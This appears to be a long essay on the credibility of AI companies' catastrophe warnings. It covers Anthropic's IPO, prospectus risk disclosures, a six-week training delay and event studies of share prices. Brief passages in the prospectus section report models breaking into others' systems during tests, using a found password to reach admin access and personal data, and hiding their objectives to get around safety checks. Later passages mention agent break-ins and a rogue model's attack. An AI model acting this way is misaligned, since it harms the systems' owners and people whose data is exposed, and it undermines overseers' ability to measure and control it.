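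But a false alarm doesn't always make people ignore the next warning. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents whom officials had told to evacuate before two hurricanes in one summer, both of which struck elsewhere. The first false alarm had little effect on who left the second time. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to salt icy roads. Participants followed advice less when it was often wrong, but made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. If that carries over to AI, Hubinger's "more than 10%" should remain more credible after a decade without a catastrophe than an unqualified prediction of doom would.

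The comparison with weather is limited, because a tornado warning proves right or wrong within an hour and forecasters issue thousands of them. AI companies have given few warnings that anyone can check. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 look like a false alarm, or at least a premature one, while outside tests mostly confirmed what Anthropic said about Mythos. Two cases from two companies are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and a warning about the next ten years can't yet be counted as a false alarm.

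People have few results to judge AI companies by, so they judge them by their promises instead. A dropped promise, such as Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause, suggests that the company will make promises easily and abandon them when they become hard to keep. That is a reason to discount its statements that commit it to nothing, but it isn't evidence that the company exaggerates danger. If a company conceals incidents, listeners can no longer take its silence as reassurance.

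A good record can also mislead. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel shows that an untrustworthy adviser may build trust by telling the truth for years while little is at stake, then exploit it in one large deception. A share sale worth $81 billion would be a tempting time to do this. But Anthropic still needs customers, staff and legislators to trust it afterwards, so it had reason to protect its reputation. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post applied the same reasoning to the November delay, arguing that a fake pause would sacrifice what trust the company has for a very minor gain, unless superintelligence was only months away and trust no longer mattered.

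### From filing to listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. The company said this gave it the option to go public and that it had not yet set the price or number of shares. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion a few days earlier.

Amodei's June proposals and his September essay both appeared while the SEC was reviewing the draft. Journalists obtained some of the draft's language about existential risk in late September, and Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that the company set the share price at $83 on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that this price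 valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

Trading began the next day. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, and that the price opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The closing price was 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks managing the sale had used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion.

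The September essay came about two months before Anthropic set its IPO price, early enough to affect what investors would pay. The price was high, so the warnings did not keep buyers away, but there is no way to tell from the price whether investors would have paid more or less if Amodei had said nothing.

### What the quiet period allowed

The quiet period exists to stop companies from selling shares through hype. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the public before it files a prospectus, and the SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the company. A confidential draft does not meet this requirement. Between June and 26 October, Anthropic therefore had to be careful about anything that might look like an advertisement for its shares.

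There are several exceptions. A company may announce that it plans an offering, as Anthropic did in June, if it gives only a few basic facts. It may also keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives customers, and privately sound out large professional investors. Statements made more than 30 days before the filing are also exempt if they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from spreading further during those 30 days.

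Amodei published his essay 44 days before the public filing, and it argues for a slower industry without promoting the shares, so it may have met the first part of the 30-day rule. It is less likely to have met the second part, because it stayed on his website. Calling it a personal essay would probably not have helped much, since it commits Anthropic to a new policy. A lawyer could argue more simply that a call to slow down is not an offer of shares.

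There is no public record of the SEC or Anthropic's own lawyers objecting to the essay. The SEC may have asked about it privately, but it normally publishes its letters to companies no sooner than 20 business days after it clears an offering, which here means mid-December at the earliest. Politicians challenged the IPO for other reasons. After Coxon resigned, Sacks said the IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated his claims. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Amodei asking for a closer look at the risks before they became tied to the stock market, as DMNews reports.

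The SEC has mostly worried about executives who boast. In 2004 the software company Salesforce postponed its IPO after a newspaper profiled its chief executive, Marc Benioff. The same year, Google had to add an interview its founders had given *Playboy* to its prospectus. A warning of disaster resembles that kind of publicity only if it makes the product sound so powerful that people want to own a share of it. Lawyers are therefore as unsure as everyone else whether these warnings attract or repel investors.

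Once a company has filed, it may promote the shares, but written offers have to follow the rules for prospectuses. According to Inquisitr, Amodei said in Anthropic's video for investors that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", and added that the company had to manage the risks carefully. He usually presents both the benefits and the risks, and he did so here, though the promise of an "age of miracles" appeals to investors more than a warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

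### Why a prospectus lists every risk

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published two days before Amodei's September essay, raised the question of how the lawyers working on the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings would describe the danger to investors. It called "We might cause the end of civilization" "a doozy of a risk factor" and included an attempt at drafting the disclosure.

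Lawyers list nearly every risk they can think of in a prospectus. If it leaves out an important fact or gets one wrong, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks can also be liable. Adding another risk takes little effort, and it gives the company a defence if that risk later comes true.

The passage on human extinction, which DMNews quotes in full, is more cautious than the headlines about it. Anthropic tells investors that its own staff, other researchers, regulators and people in the industry have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. The company reports these concerns but gives no probability, although Amodei had given one on television.

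The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that the prospectus deserves more trust than his public statements. It says that for five years existential risk was an "unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because it set the brand apart, whereas the company is legally liable for a prospectus. This is only half right, because liability mainly punishes a company for leaving a risk out, and investors rarely lose money because a company overstated one. In terms of the worked example, a company advised by careful lawyers would mention extinction about as often whether or not the danger was real, so the mention should hardly change anyone's mind.

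The length of the list is not much better as evidence. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus of Meta, Facebook's owner. But the section for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that isn't expected to cause a global catastrophe, has 50,400. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's section is 93 pages long, while that of SpaceX, which competes with it in AI, is 38. Mills also writes that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. So the warning is not yet standard wording, though later AI companies may copy it.

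Specific facts are better evidence than general fears, because a company has no reason to invent facts that embarrass it. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened, so Anthropic would have risked a lawsuit by presenting such break-ins as only a possibility.

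Anthropic also makes admissions in the filing that weaken its claim to be the careful company. It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", Nolan reports. According to The Straits Times, the company admits that the returns on its safety investment are unclear and stresses that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

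Anthropic also lists its outspokenness about safety as a business risk, telling investors that its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. This suggests that the company knows its warnings can hurt its business, which would make them more credible. But a document that lists every risk would include this one even if the company expected to gain overall from speaking out. Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by emphasizing safety.

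Anthropic also says in the filing that a serious accident at any AI company could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". It evidently doesn't expect all regulation to work in its favour, though it could still prefer the rules it proposes.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

By contrast, the day before Amodei's essay, Altman put off OpenAI's IPO until at least 2027, citing safety. His promise to defy investors if necessary would also be easier to keep without public shareholders.

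Postponing a share sale is a bigger sacrifice than writing an essay, because OpenAI has to raise money some other way and its staff and investors wait longer to sell their shares. OpenAI was already preparing the sale, and Semafor had named the law firms working on it the day before Altman's promise. But Altman made the promise on 11 September, so it ruled out a listing for less than four months, and few companies could have gone from preparation to listing much faster than that.

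A company that didn't care about safety might also have waited. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems less than two months earlier, and OpenAI would have had to describe the incident in its prospectus under threat of lawsuits. Anthropic was also about to ask the same investors for more than $80 billion. These commercial reasons make the delay only weak evidence that Altman is worried. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI kept postponing while the market was good and its rivals were raising money.

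Going public is not evidence of insincerity either. Anthropic says it needs to be at the frontier to make the industry safer. Developing frontier models is expensive, so a company with that strategy would sell shares whether or not it was sincere.

### The six-week training delay

On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

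The delay was one of several measures. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders in building more capable models. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

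Anthropic gives something up by taking these measures. New models attract customers, so delaying a release probably reduces revenue sooner than delaying the training of a model that nobody can buy yet. Moving staff may be a bigger sacrifice, since experienced researchers are scarce and rivals would gladly hire them. Six weeks also matters more than it used to. Ortutay reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, halting completely for six weeks would give up as much progress as a 12-week halt would have in 2025.

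But the halt was only partial, since Anthropic continued its research and kept selling its existing models. It could also use the idle computing power for customers or experiments. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and be spending the time on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out from the essay, but the embedded evaluators could if Anthropic let them see the original schedule and publish their findings.

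Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, a six-week delay to the big training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the research that makes models better continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

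If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one, the wait would have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how the wait would affect when superintelligence (ASI) arrives.

| Measure | Estimate by | Median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
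| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence comes 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence comes 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later |

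The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they come from the same forecasting model. Lifland also stresses that his figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, which is much more than any of these measures is estimated to add.

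In September, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be proposing that it slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), written after he read the November essay, revises the 50 to 85. Lifland is less critical. He wants an immediate pause in AI research while governments negotiate, but he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice.

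A measure can do little for safety and still be a good signal if an insincere company would be unlikely to take it, just as Spence's degree could reveal ability without teaching anything. The delay is forecast to hold back capabilities by three days, which would probably give rivals only a small advantage. An insincere company might accept that to protect a reputation for caution. It would be much less likely to move its senior researchers off the work that keeps it ahead, so the staff moves are the stronger signal, provided they last.

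The timing weakens the signal further. If Anthropic had announced the delay before 18 November, it would have risked a lower price on 980 million shares. When it announced the delay on the 30th, it already had the money from the IPO, and the new shareholders carried much of the risk. Its founders and staff would still lose money if the shares fell, since insiders usually can't sell for months after an IPO. The shares rose sharply that day, though Anthropic could not have been sure they would.

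The timing has innocent explanations. The training run was due to start in November anyway, and a company in the middle of an offering has to be careful about announcing new plans. But legal caution doesn't fully explain the timing, because Amodei published his essay before the usual period of caution had ended. For 25 days after a listing like this one, dealers still have to give buyers the prospectus, and lawyers usually advise the company to stay cautious.

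He wrote that Anthropic had "recently" decided on the delay. If it made the decision before it sold the shares, its lawyers would have had to consider whether buyers needed to know. According to DMNews, Amodei had already promised at the opening bell on 19 November to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", but that promise was general and gave no date.

Anthropic also had reasons to want good publicity by then. Hundreds of prominent people had just declared it unsafe, and its shares had briefly fallen below $83 the week before, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Nolan reports that rumours were spreading that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic may have planned the delay long before any of this, but because the delay also answered its critics, it is harder to read as a sign of worry.

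Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company has a mixed record of doing the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't see. January will be a better test, because if Anthropic extends the delay while OpenAI and Google release stronger models, it will be accepting a disadvantage that an insincere company would try hard to avoid.

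## Whether warnings move share prices

Investors can respond to a warning within hours, long before anyone has run a poll or passed a law. On Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell around the world, and most news reports attributed the fall to the essay's call for a slowdown. But Nvidia's share price moves every day, sometimes by several percent, so the timing doesn't prove that the essay caused the fall. Economists therefore start by estimating how the shares would have moved without the news.

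### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's movement after some news with the movement that its past behaviour would predict. The difference is the abnormal return, the part of the movement that the whole market's movement does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Alpha is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and beta is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Researchers estimate both from past returns, often over about a year. They also have to decide which trading day to match with the news. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, and researchers usually count weekend news as arriving on the next trading day. *The echo chamber effect resounds on financial markets* (2022), a study of shares that became popular on social media, follows this rule.

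Nvidia closed 3.3% lower that Monday, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Nvidia's shares tend to swing more than the market, so we assume a beta of 1.7, with an alpha of zero. The market's fall then explains about 0.8 percentage points (1.7 × 0.48%) of Nvidia's fall, and the remaining drop of 2.5 percentage points is the abnormal return.

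Whether that is unusual depends on how much Nvidia's abnormal return varies on ordinary days. If its standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is 2%, chance alone would produce an abnormal return of 2.5% or more in either direction on roughly one trading day in five. Researchers normally call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which here would take an abnormal return of about 3.9% in either direction. So Nvidia's fall alone is not good evidence that the essay had any effect, though it doesn't rule one out.

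Other reasonable values of beta lead to the same conclusion. The abnormal return would be −2.8% with a beta of 1 and −2.1% with a beta of 2.5. Nvidia is also a large part of the S&P 500, so the formula attributes some of the effect of Nvidia's own bad news to the market. If Nvidia made up 8% of the index, it caused more than half of the index's fall that day. Leaving it out of the index would make its abnormal return about −2.9%, which is still not significant.

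Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging over several events. With the same 2% noise, an average abnormal return of −2.5% over three similar warnings would be significant, as would an average of −1% over 16. But few warnings have resembled the one in September, when the heads of several rival companies called for a slowdown on the same weekend.

### Which shares fell and which rose

The rest of the market is more informative than Nvidia alone, because investors did not sell everything connected with AI.

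| Share or group | Change at the close on 14 September |
|---|---|
| ASML, which makes machines for chip factories | −6% |
| Micron and Sandisk, which make memory and storage | about −5% |
| AMD, a rival of Nvidia | −4% |
| Nvidia | −3.3% |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −1.67% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Communication services companies in the S&P 500, including Alphabet and Meta | +2.79% |
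| Adobe (design software) | +5.3% |
| Intuit (tax software) | +5.5% |
| Autodesk (engineering software) | +7.8% |

The figures for the software companies come from Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. Choe also reports that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The index still fell because the largest companies carry the most weight in it.

Hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large data centers, did much better than the chipmakers that supply them. Late that morning, Roytburg reported that Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Amazon was down about 1.6%, while the main index of chip shares was down almost 6%. By the close, the sector dominated by Alphabet and Meta had gained 2.79%, so their rise probably lasted beyond the morning.

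### Two explanations for the split

Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst who doubted that any slowdown was happening, explained to Roytburg why a real one would hurt chipmakers more than their hyperscaler customers. If AI keeps improving exponentially, hyperscalers have to keep building data centers to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect the profits from what they have built. Luria predicted they would "just digest what they have". He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it cut back on building warehouses and its cash flow surged.

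Suppose a hyperscaler takes in $150 billion a year after running costs and spends $130 billion on data centers, leaving $20 billion. If it halves its data center spending, it has $85 billion left, more than four times as much, and its data center suppliers' sales to it fall by half.

The five largest American technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). At the forecast rate, a 10% cut would take about $76 billion a year away from chipmakers, builders and other suppliers.

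Wachter and Wachter also warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with spending, which is a problem for Luria's argument. Slower progress helps a hyperscaler only if customers still want the capacity it has already built. If customers were waiting for better models before buying more AI, the hyperscaler could stop building and still have half-empty data centers.

Dan Ives, another well-known technology analyst, did not think spending was in danger. He argued on X that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing down either. Z.AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

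Luria would say that Meta rose because it could save money, and Ives that it rose because it could catch up with its rivals. They disagree about the chipmakers, because if Ives is right, other customers would buy the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't buy. Investors who sold Nvidia on Monday were betting that Ives was wrong. But Luria himself pointed out that no laboratory had announced a halt to training, so he had no reason to expect hyperscalers to cut their spending immediately.

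The fall in chip shares was modest for a threat of this kind, but investors can take a warning seriously and still doubt that anyone will act on it. If investors thought a coordinated slowdown would make Nvidia worth 30% less, an abnormal return of −2.5% would mean they considered such a slowdown about eight percentage points more likely than before the weekend.

### A precedent from January 2025

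Investors had treated chipmakers differently from some of their customers once before. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good at reasoning as OpenAI's best, and reported that it was very cheap to train. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares that release with the release of Kimi K3, another strong Chinese model, in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but different companies' shares fell most.

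After R1, Nvidia lost 17.0% in one trading day while Meta gained 1.9%. Taboga argues that investors took R1's low cost as a sign that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. Under the worked example's assumptions, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −14.5%, seven times the normal noise. An event study can easily detect an effect of that size from one day of data.

Kimi K3 was mainly one more competitor for companies that sell models, and shares in two of its Chinese rivals fell most, Zhipu AI by 35.1% and MiniMax by 17.1%. The model was not especially cheap, so investors learned little from it about demand for chips. Nvidia fell 4.6%, less than Alphabet or Meta.

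The pattern on 14 September 2026 resembles the one after R1 on a smaller scale, except that Alphabet and Microsoft fell after R1. Taboga cautions that both of his episodes overlapped with other important news, such as company earnings reports, and he does not claim to have isolated the effect of either model. Still, the precedent makes Luria's explanation more convincing, even though he gave it after prices had moved, because investors had already responded similarly to a different reason for buying fewer chips.

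### Oil, interest rates and OpenAI's postponed share sale

Investors had a lot of bad news to react to besides Amodei's essay. An attack had put an important Saudi oil pipeline out of action, and Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel that morning. The interest rate on 10-year American government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. High oil prices and a bad inflation report the previous Friday had also led traders to expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday. Market prices implied an 88% probability of a rise, according to Xinhua.

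The S&P 500 is a poor measure of the essay's effect. Expensive oil and higher interest rates hurt most companies, so the index might have fallen 0.48% even if Amodei had written nothing. It could also have risen without the essay, or fallen further without the gains in software shares.

The gap between chipmakers and hyperscalers is better evidence because these pressures affect both groups. A rise in interest rates gives investors a reason to sell Nvidia but little reason to buy Meta. At the close, communication services companies had outperformed Nvidia by 6.1 percentage points. If their beta is 1.1, the market's fall explains only 0.3 points of that. If the gap normally varies by about 2.5 points a day, the remaining 5.8 points would be statistically significant, although Nvidia's fall alone was not.

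That calculation favours the essay more than a strict test would. Someone who waits until the market has closed and then looks for the most striking gap will usually find one, even on an uneventful day. The sector also includes media and telephone companies, which may have had good news of their own.

Prices during the day also suggest that oil did not cause Nvidia's fall. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, was down 1.3% early in the day but recovered to close 0.56% lower. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) credits the partial recovery to a moderate fall in oil prices and says the safety debate weighed mainly on chip shares. Nvidia hardly recovered. It was down more than 3% late that morning and closed 3.3% lower. AMD recovered a little, from a loss of 5–6% to 4%.

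The other news that weekend included Altman's postponement of OpenAI's share sale, which meant that SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large stake in OpenAI, would have to wait longer to cash in. SoftBank's shares fell 10.7% in Tokyo, by far the largest of the losses Choe reports. Counting this fall as a response to the safety warning would exaggerate the warning's effect, though Altman gave safety as his reason for the delay.

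Chip shares had also been falling for other reasons. Choe reports that investors had worried for some time that AI shares had become too expensive. *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the index of chip shares dropped by as much as 6% on 28 July, the day the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. The South Korean market, where the fall began, had closed nearly 11% lower hours earlier, and American chip shares were already in their fourth losing session in a row, so it would be careless to attribute the drop to the letter in an event study.

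### The recovery

The losses did not last long. On 21 September, one week after the sell-off, the Nasdaq rose 599 points to a record high. *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High* (Venema, 2026) reports that Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm surged because investors were optimistic about a new AI agent from Meta. Over that whole week, chipmakers soared while software companies sank (Holloway, 2026, *The Weekly Close*), almost exactly the reverse of 14 September.

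The first response may have been reasonable even though share prices recovered quickly, because investors learned more during the week. Trump rejected a slowdown, and no company stopped training its models. If investors had thought a slowdown slightly more likely on the Monday, they then had good reason to change their minds. Meta's new agent also fitted Ives's prediction that other developers would keep pushing ahead.

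The reversal shows that the essay did no lasting damage to the AI industry's share prices as a whole. It also supports the idea that chipmakers' and software companies' shares move in opposite directions on news about the speed of AI progress. Investors bought software shares and sold chipmakers when they expected slower progress, then did the opposite when they became more optimistic about AI.

American shares fell again on 28 September. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) links the fall to the war with Iran and to an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. Investors should learn more from an actual attack than from a prediction of one. But news of the war came at the same time, so nobody can tell from the fall how much the attack mattered.

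### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Anthropic went public in November, so investors could for the first time respond to its announcements by trading its shares. Nolan reports that the shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November, after Amodei announced the six-week training delay. Investors seem to have rewarded the company's caution, since a delay might otherwise have put them off.

An event study can't test this properly, because Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days and researchers need a longer history to estimate alpha, beta and the normal amount of noise. *Multi-Label Topic Model for Financial Textual Data* (2023), for example, requires at least 73 days of past returns. The few days of data available suggest a lot of noise. On the first day of trading, the price fell almost 13% from open to close, with no bad news to explain it. A 7% rise may therefore be fairly ordinary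 for these shares.

The weekend's rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption are another possible explanation. Nolan reports that they made many people worry about the security of the internet, but an investor might take them as a sign that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. The rumours had some basis. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that one of Anthropic's models had found results in lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and that Anthropic published them on 30 November. The rumours and Amodei's announcement both reached investors between Friday's close and Monday's opening, so even minute-by-minute prices could not separate their effects.

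The delay itself should have cost shareholders very little. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated what Anthropic would have to earn to justify the $965 billion valuation private investors gave it in May. In his main scenario, about three quarters of that value comes from earnings more than ten years away. If all of Anthropic's future earnings arrived six weeks late, the company would be worth only 1.6% less at the 15% annual return Peterson assumes investors want. Investors could easily miss a loss of that size among the other news.

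A longer slowdown would cost Anthropic much more. The company would be worth 13% less if the same earnings arrived a year late, and 24% less if they arrived two years late. In September Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. Slower AI progress would not necessarily delay every sale, since Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. But losing customers to a faster rival could cost it more than the delay itself. The response to a six-week delay is therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a slowdown as long as Amodei wanted.

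Shareholders might have welcomed the announcement for other reasons. They may have thought that better security would prevent an expensive theft or accident, or that the laws Amodei proposed would hold back Anthropic's rivals. Some may have concluded that a model worth delaying must be very powerful. The rise in the share price fits all of these explanations equally well.

### February 2026

The sell-offs of February 2026 were larger than the one in September, though no AI company had warned of a catastrophe. At the start of the month, Anthropic released a tool for legal work such as reviewing contracts, and its four-paragraph announcement triggered a sell-off. Ford and Reinicke (2026) report in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* that the software companies in one widely traded fund lost almost $1 trillion in value over seven days.

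Investors worried less about the legal tool itself than about Anthropic doing the same to other kinds of software. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, suggested that sales, marketing or finance might be next. The losses spread to publishers of financial data, Indian outsourcing companies and lenders to software companies. Yet big software makers such as Salesforce had not reported losing customers to AI. There was other bad news too, as Alphabet said it would spend more on AI than investors had expected and Arm gave a disappointing sales forecast.

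Later that month, investors sold shares after reading an imagined account of 2028 by Citrini Research, a firm that writes about investing and does not develop AI. In it, AI agents replace workers, the workers spend less, and struggling companies replace even more of them. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* notes that Citrini was careful to call this "a scenario" rather than "a forecast". The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 1.7% on 23 February, with the worst losses in the industries the scenario described. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reports that uncertainty about tariffs was also a factor.

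Citrini had no inside knowledge of any unreleased model. If its scenario did move prices, then a text about AI can frighten investors without an expert author, and a fall in share prices after a developer's warning is not evidence that the developer knows something. Investors were also unusually nervous. Fortune (2026) reported that Yardeni Research, an investment consultancy, said they had "AI derangement syndrome" because they were avoiding even Nvidia after it reported excellent results.

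The sell-off eased the next day, when Anthropic announced partnerships with software companies. According to Semafor's *AI-fueled stock slide subsides* (2026), traders became more confident that AI would add to traditional software instead of replacing it.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a small event study of 24 February, which adds up abnormal returns from the day before to the day after. Shares in technology services companies, whose income AI threatened most directly, lost the most. Trading was about twice its normal level both in these shares and in the comparison group, so investors were paying attention to many companies but mainly marking down the ones at risk. The paper presents this result as exploratory. Its three-day window also includes the fall on 23 February, so the study cannot separate the effect of Anthropic's news from that of Citrini's scenario.

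In February, investors sold shares in software companies because they expected AI to improve quickly. In September, they bought shares in Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe after AI executives called for slower progress. Choe observes that these shares had fallen earlier because of fears about competitors that use AI. A lower risk from AI can explain why they rose so much on a bad day for the market, which expensive oil can't easily explain.

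### Studies of model releases

Economists have studied the market's response to new AI models more thoroughly than its response to warnings. Models come out often enough for researchers to average over many events, and their release dates are easy to find.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines American government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save for the future, and so do people who expect it to kill them. If investors started to believe either prediction, they would want fewer bonds, so bond prices would fall and yields would rise.

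In a paper revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi examine 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Average yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks, a large change for one of the world's biggest and most heavily traded markets.

To check that this was not a coincidence, they drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields had changed around those dates. After they corrected for testing many different bonds, the fall was still significant over the 15 trading days before and after each release, but not over the 30 days before and after. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected general AI to arrive sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the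 other 13.

These results suggest that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they do not show that investors fear extinction. In the simplest economic model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth in living standards, or think that an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited plenty, has become less likely. It would be odd for investors to worry less about extinction because AI was improving faster. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. For example, AI might make wealthy people richer, and they might put much of the extra money into safe bonds. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Björkegren, finds by contrast that yields rose around releases of open-weight models.

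The yield on 10-year bonds rose from 4.96% to 4.98% on 14 September 2026. Growing fear of extinction should raise yields, but this change was tiny, and oil prices and the expected interest rate rise explain it at least as well.

Andrews and Farboodi found that model releases had little effect on shares, with Nvidia and the S&P 500 mostly behaving as they did around the random dates. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) compared companies with one another and did find an effect. It used usage records for more than 400 AI models to identify the companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows quickly. In the five days around the release of a frontier model, the shares most strongly linked to AI use beat those with the weakest link by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which is only weakly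 significant.

The two results are compatible because a new model can help some companies and hurt others without changing the index much, as the September sell-off did. Neither study tested warnings, but both provide evidence that investors respond to news about what AI can do.

### Spending, capability or regulation

A warning could affect share prices by changing what investors expect about company spending, the pace of AI progress, or government rules. Each change should affect a different set of companies.

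| If investors expect... | Chipmakers | Alphabet and Meta | Software companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| less spending on data centers | Fall | Rise | Little change |
| slower improvement in AI | Fall | Could go either way | Rise |
| costly rules for frontier developers | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| **What happened on 14 September** | **Fell** | **Rose** | **Rose** |

Lower expected spending best explains why the shares of chipmakers and hyperscalers moved differently, and the response to DeepSeek's R1 supports this explanation. It does not explain why software companies rose so strongly, but slower expected improvement in AI does, and the events of February support that. Slower improvement would also give hyperscalers less reason to build data centers, so the two explanations fit together. They account for most of the price movements on 14 September, although one day of trading is not enough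 to measure either effect.

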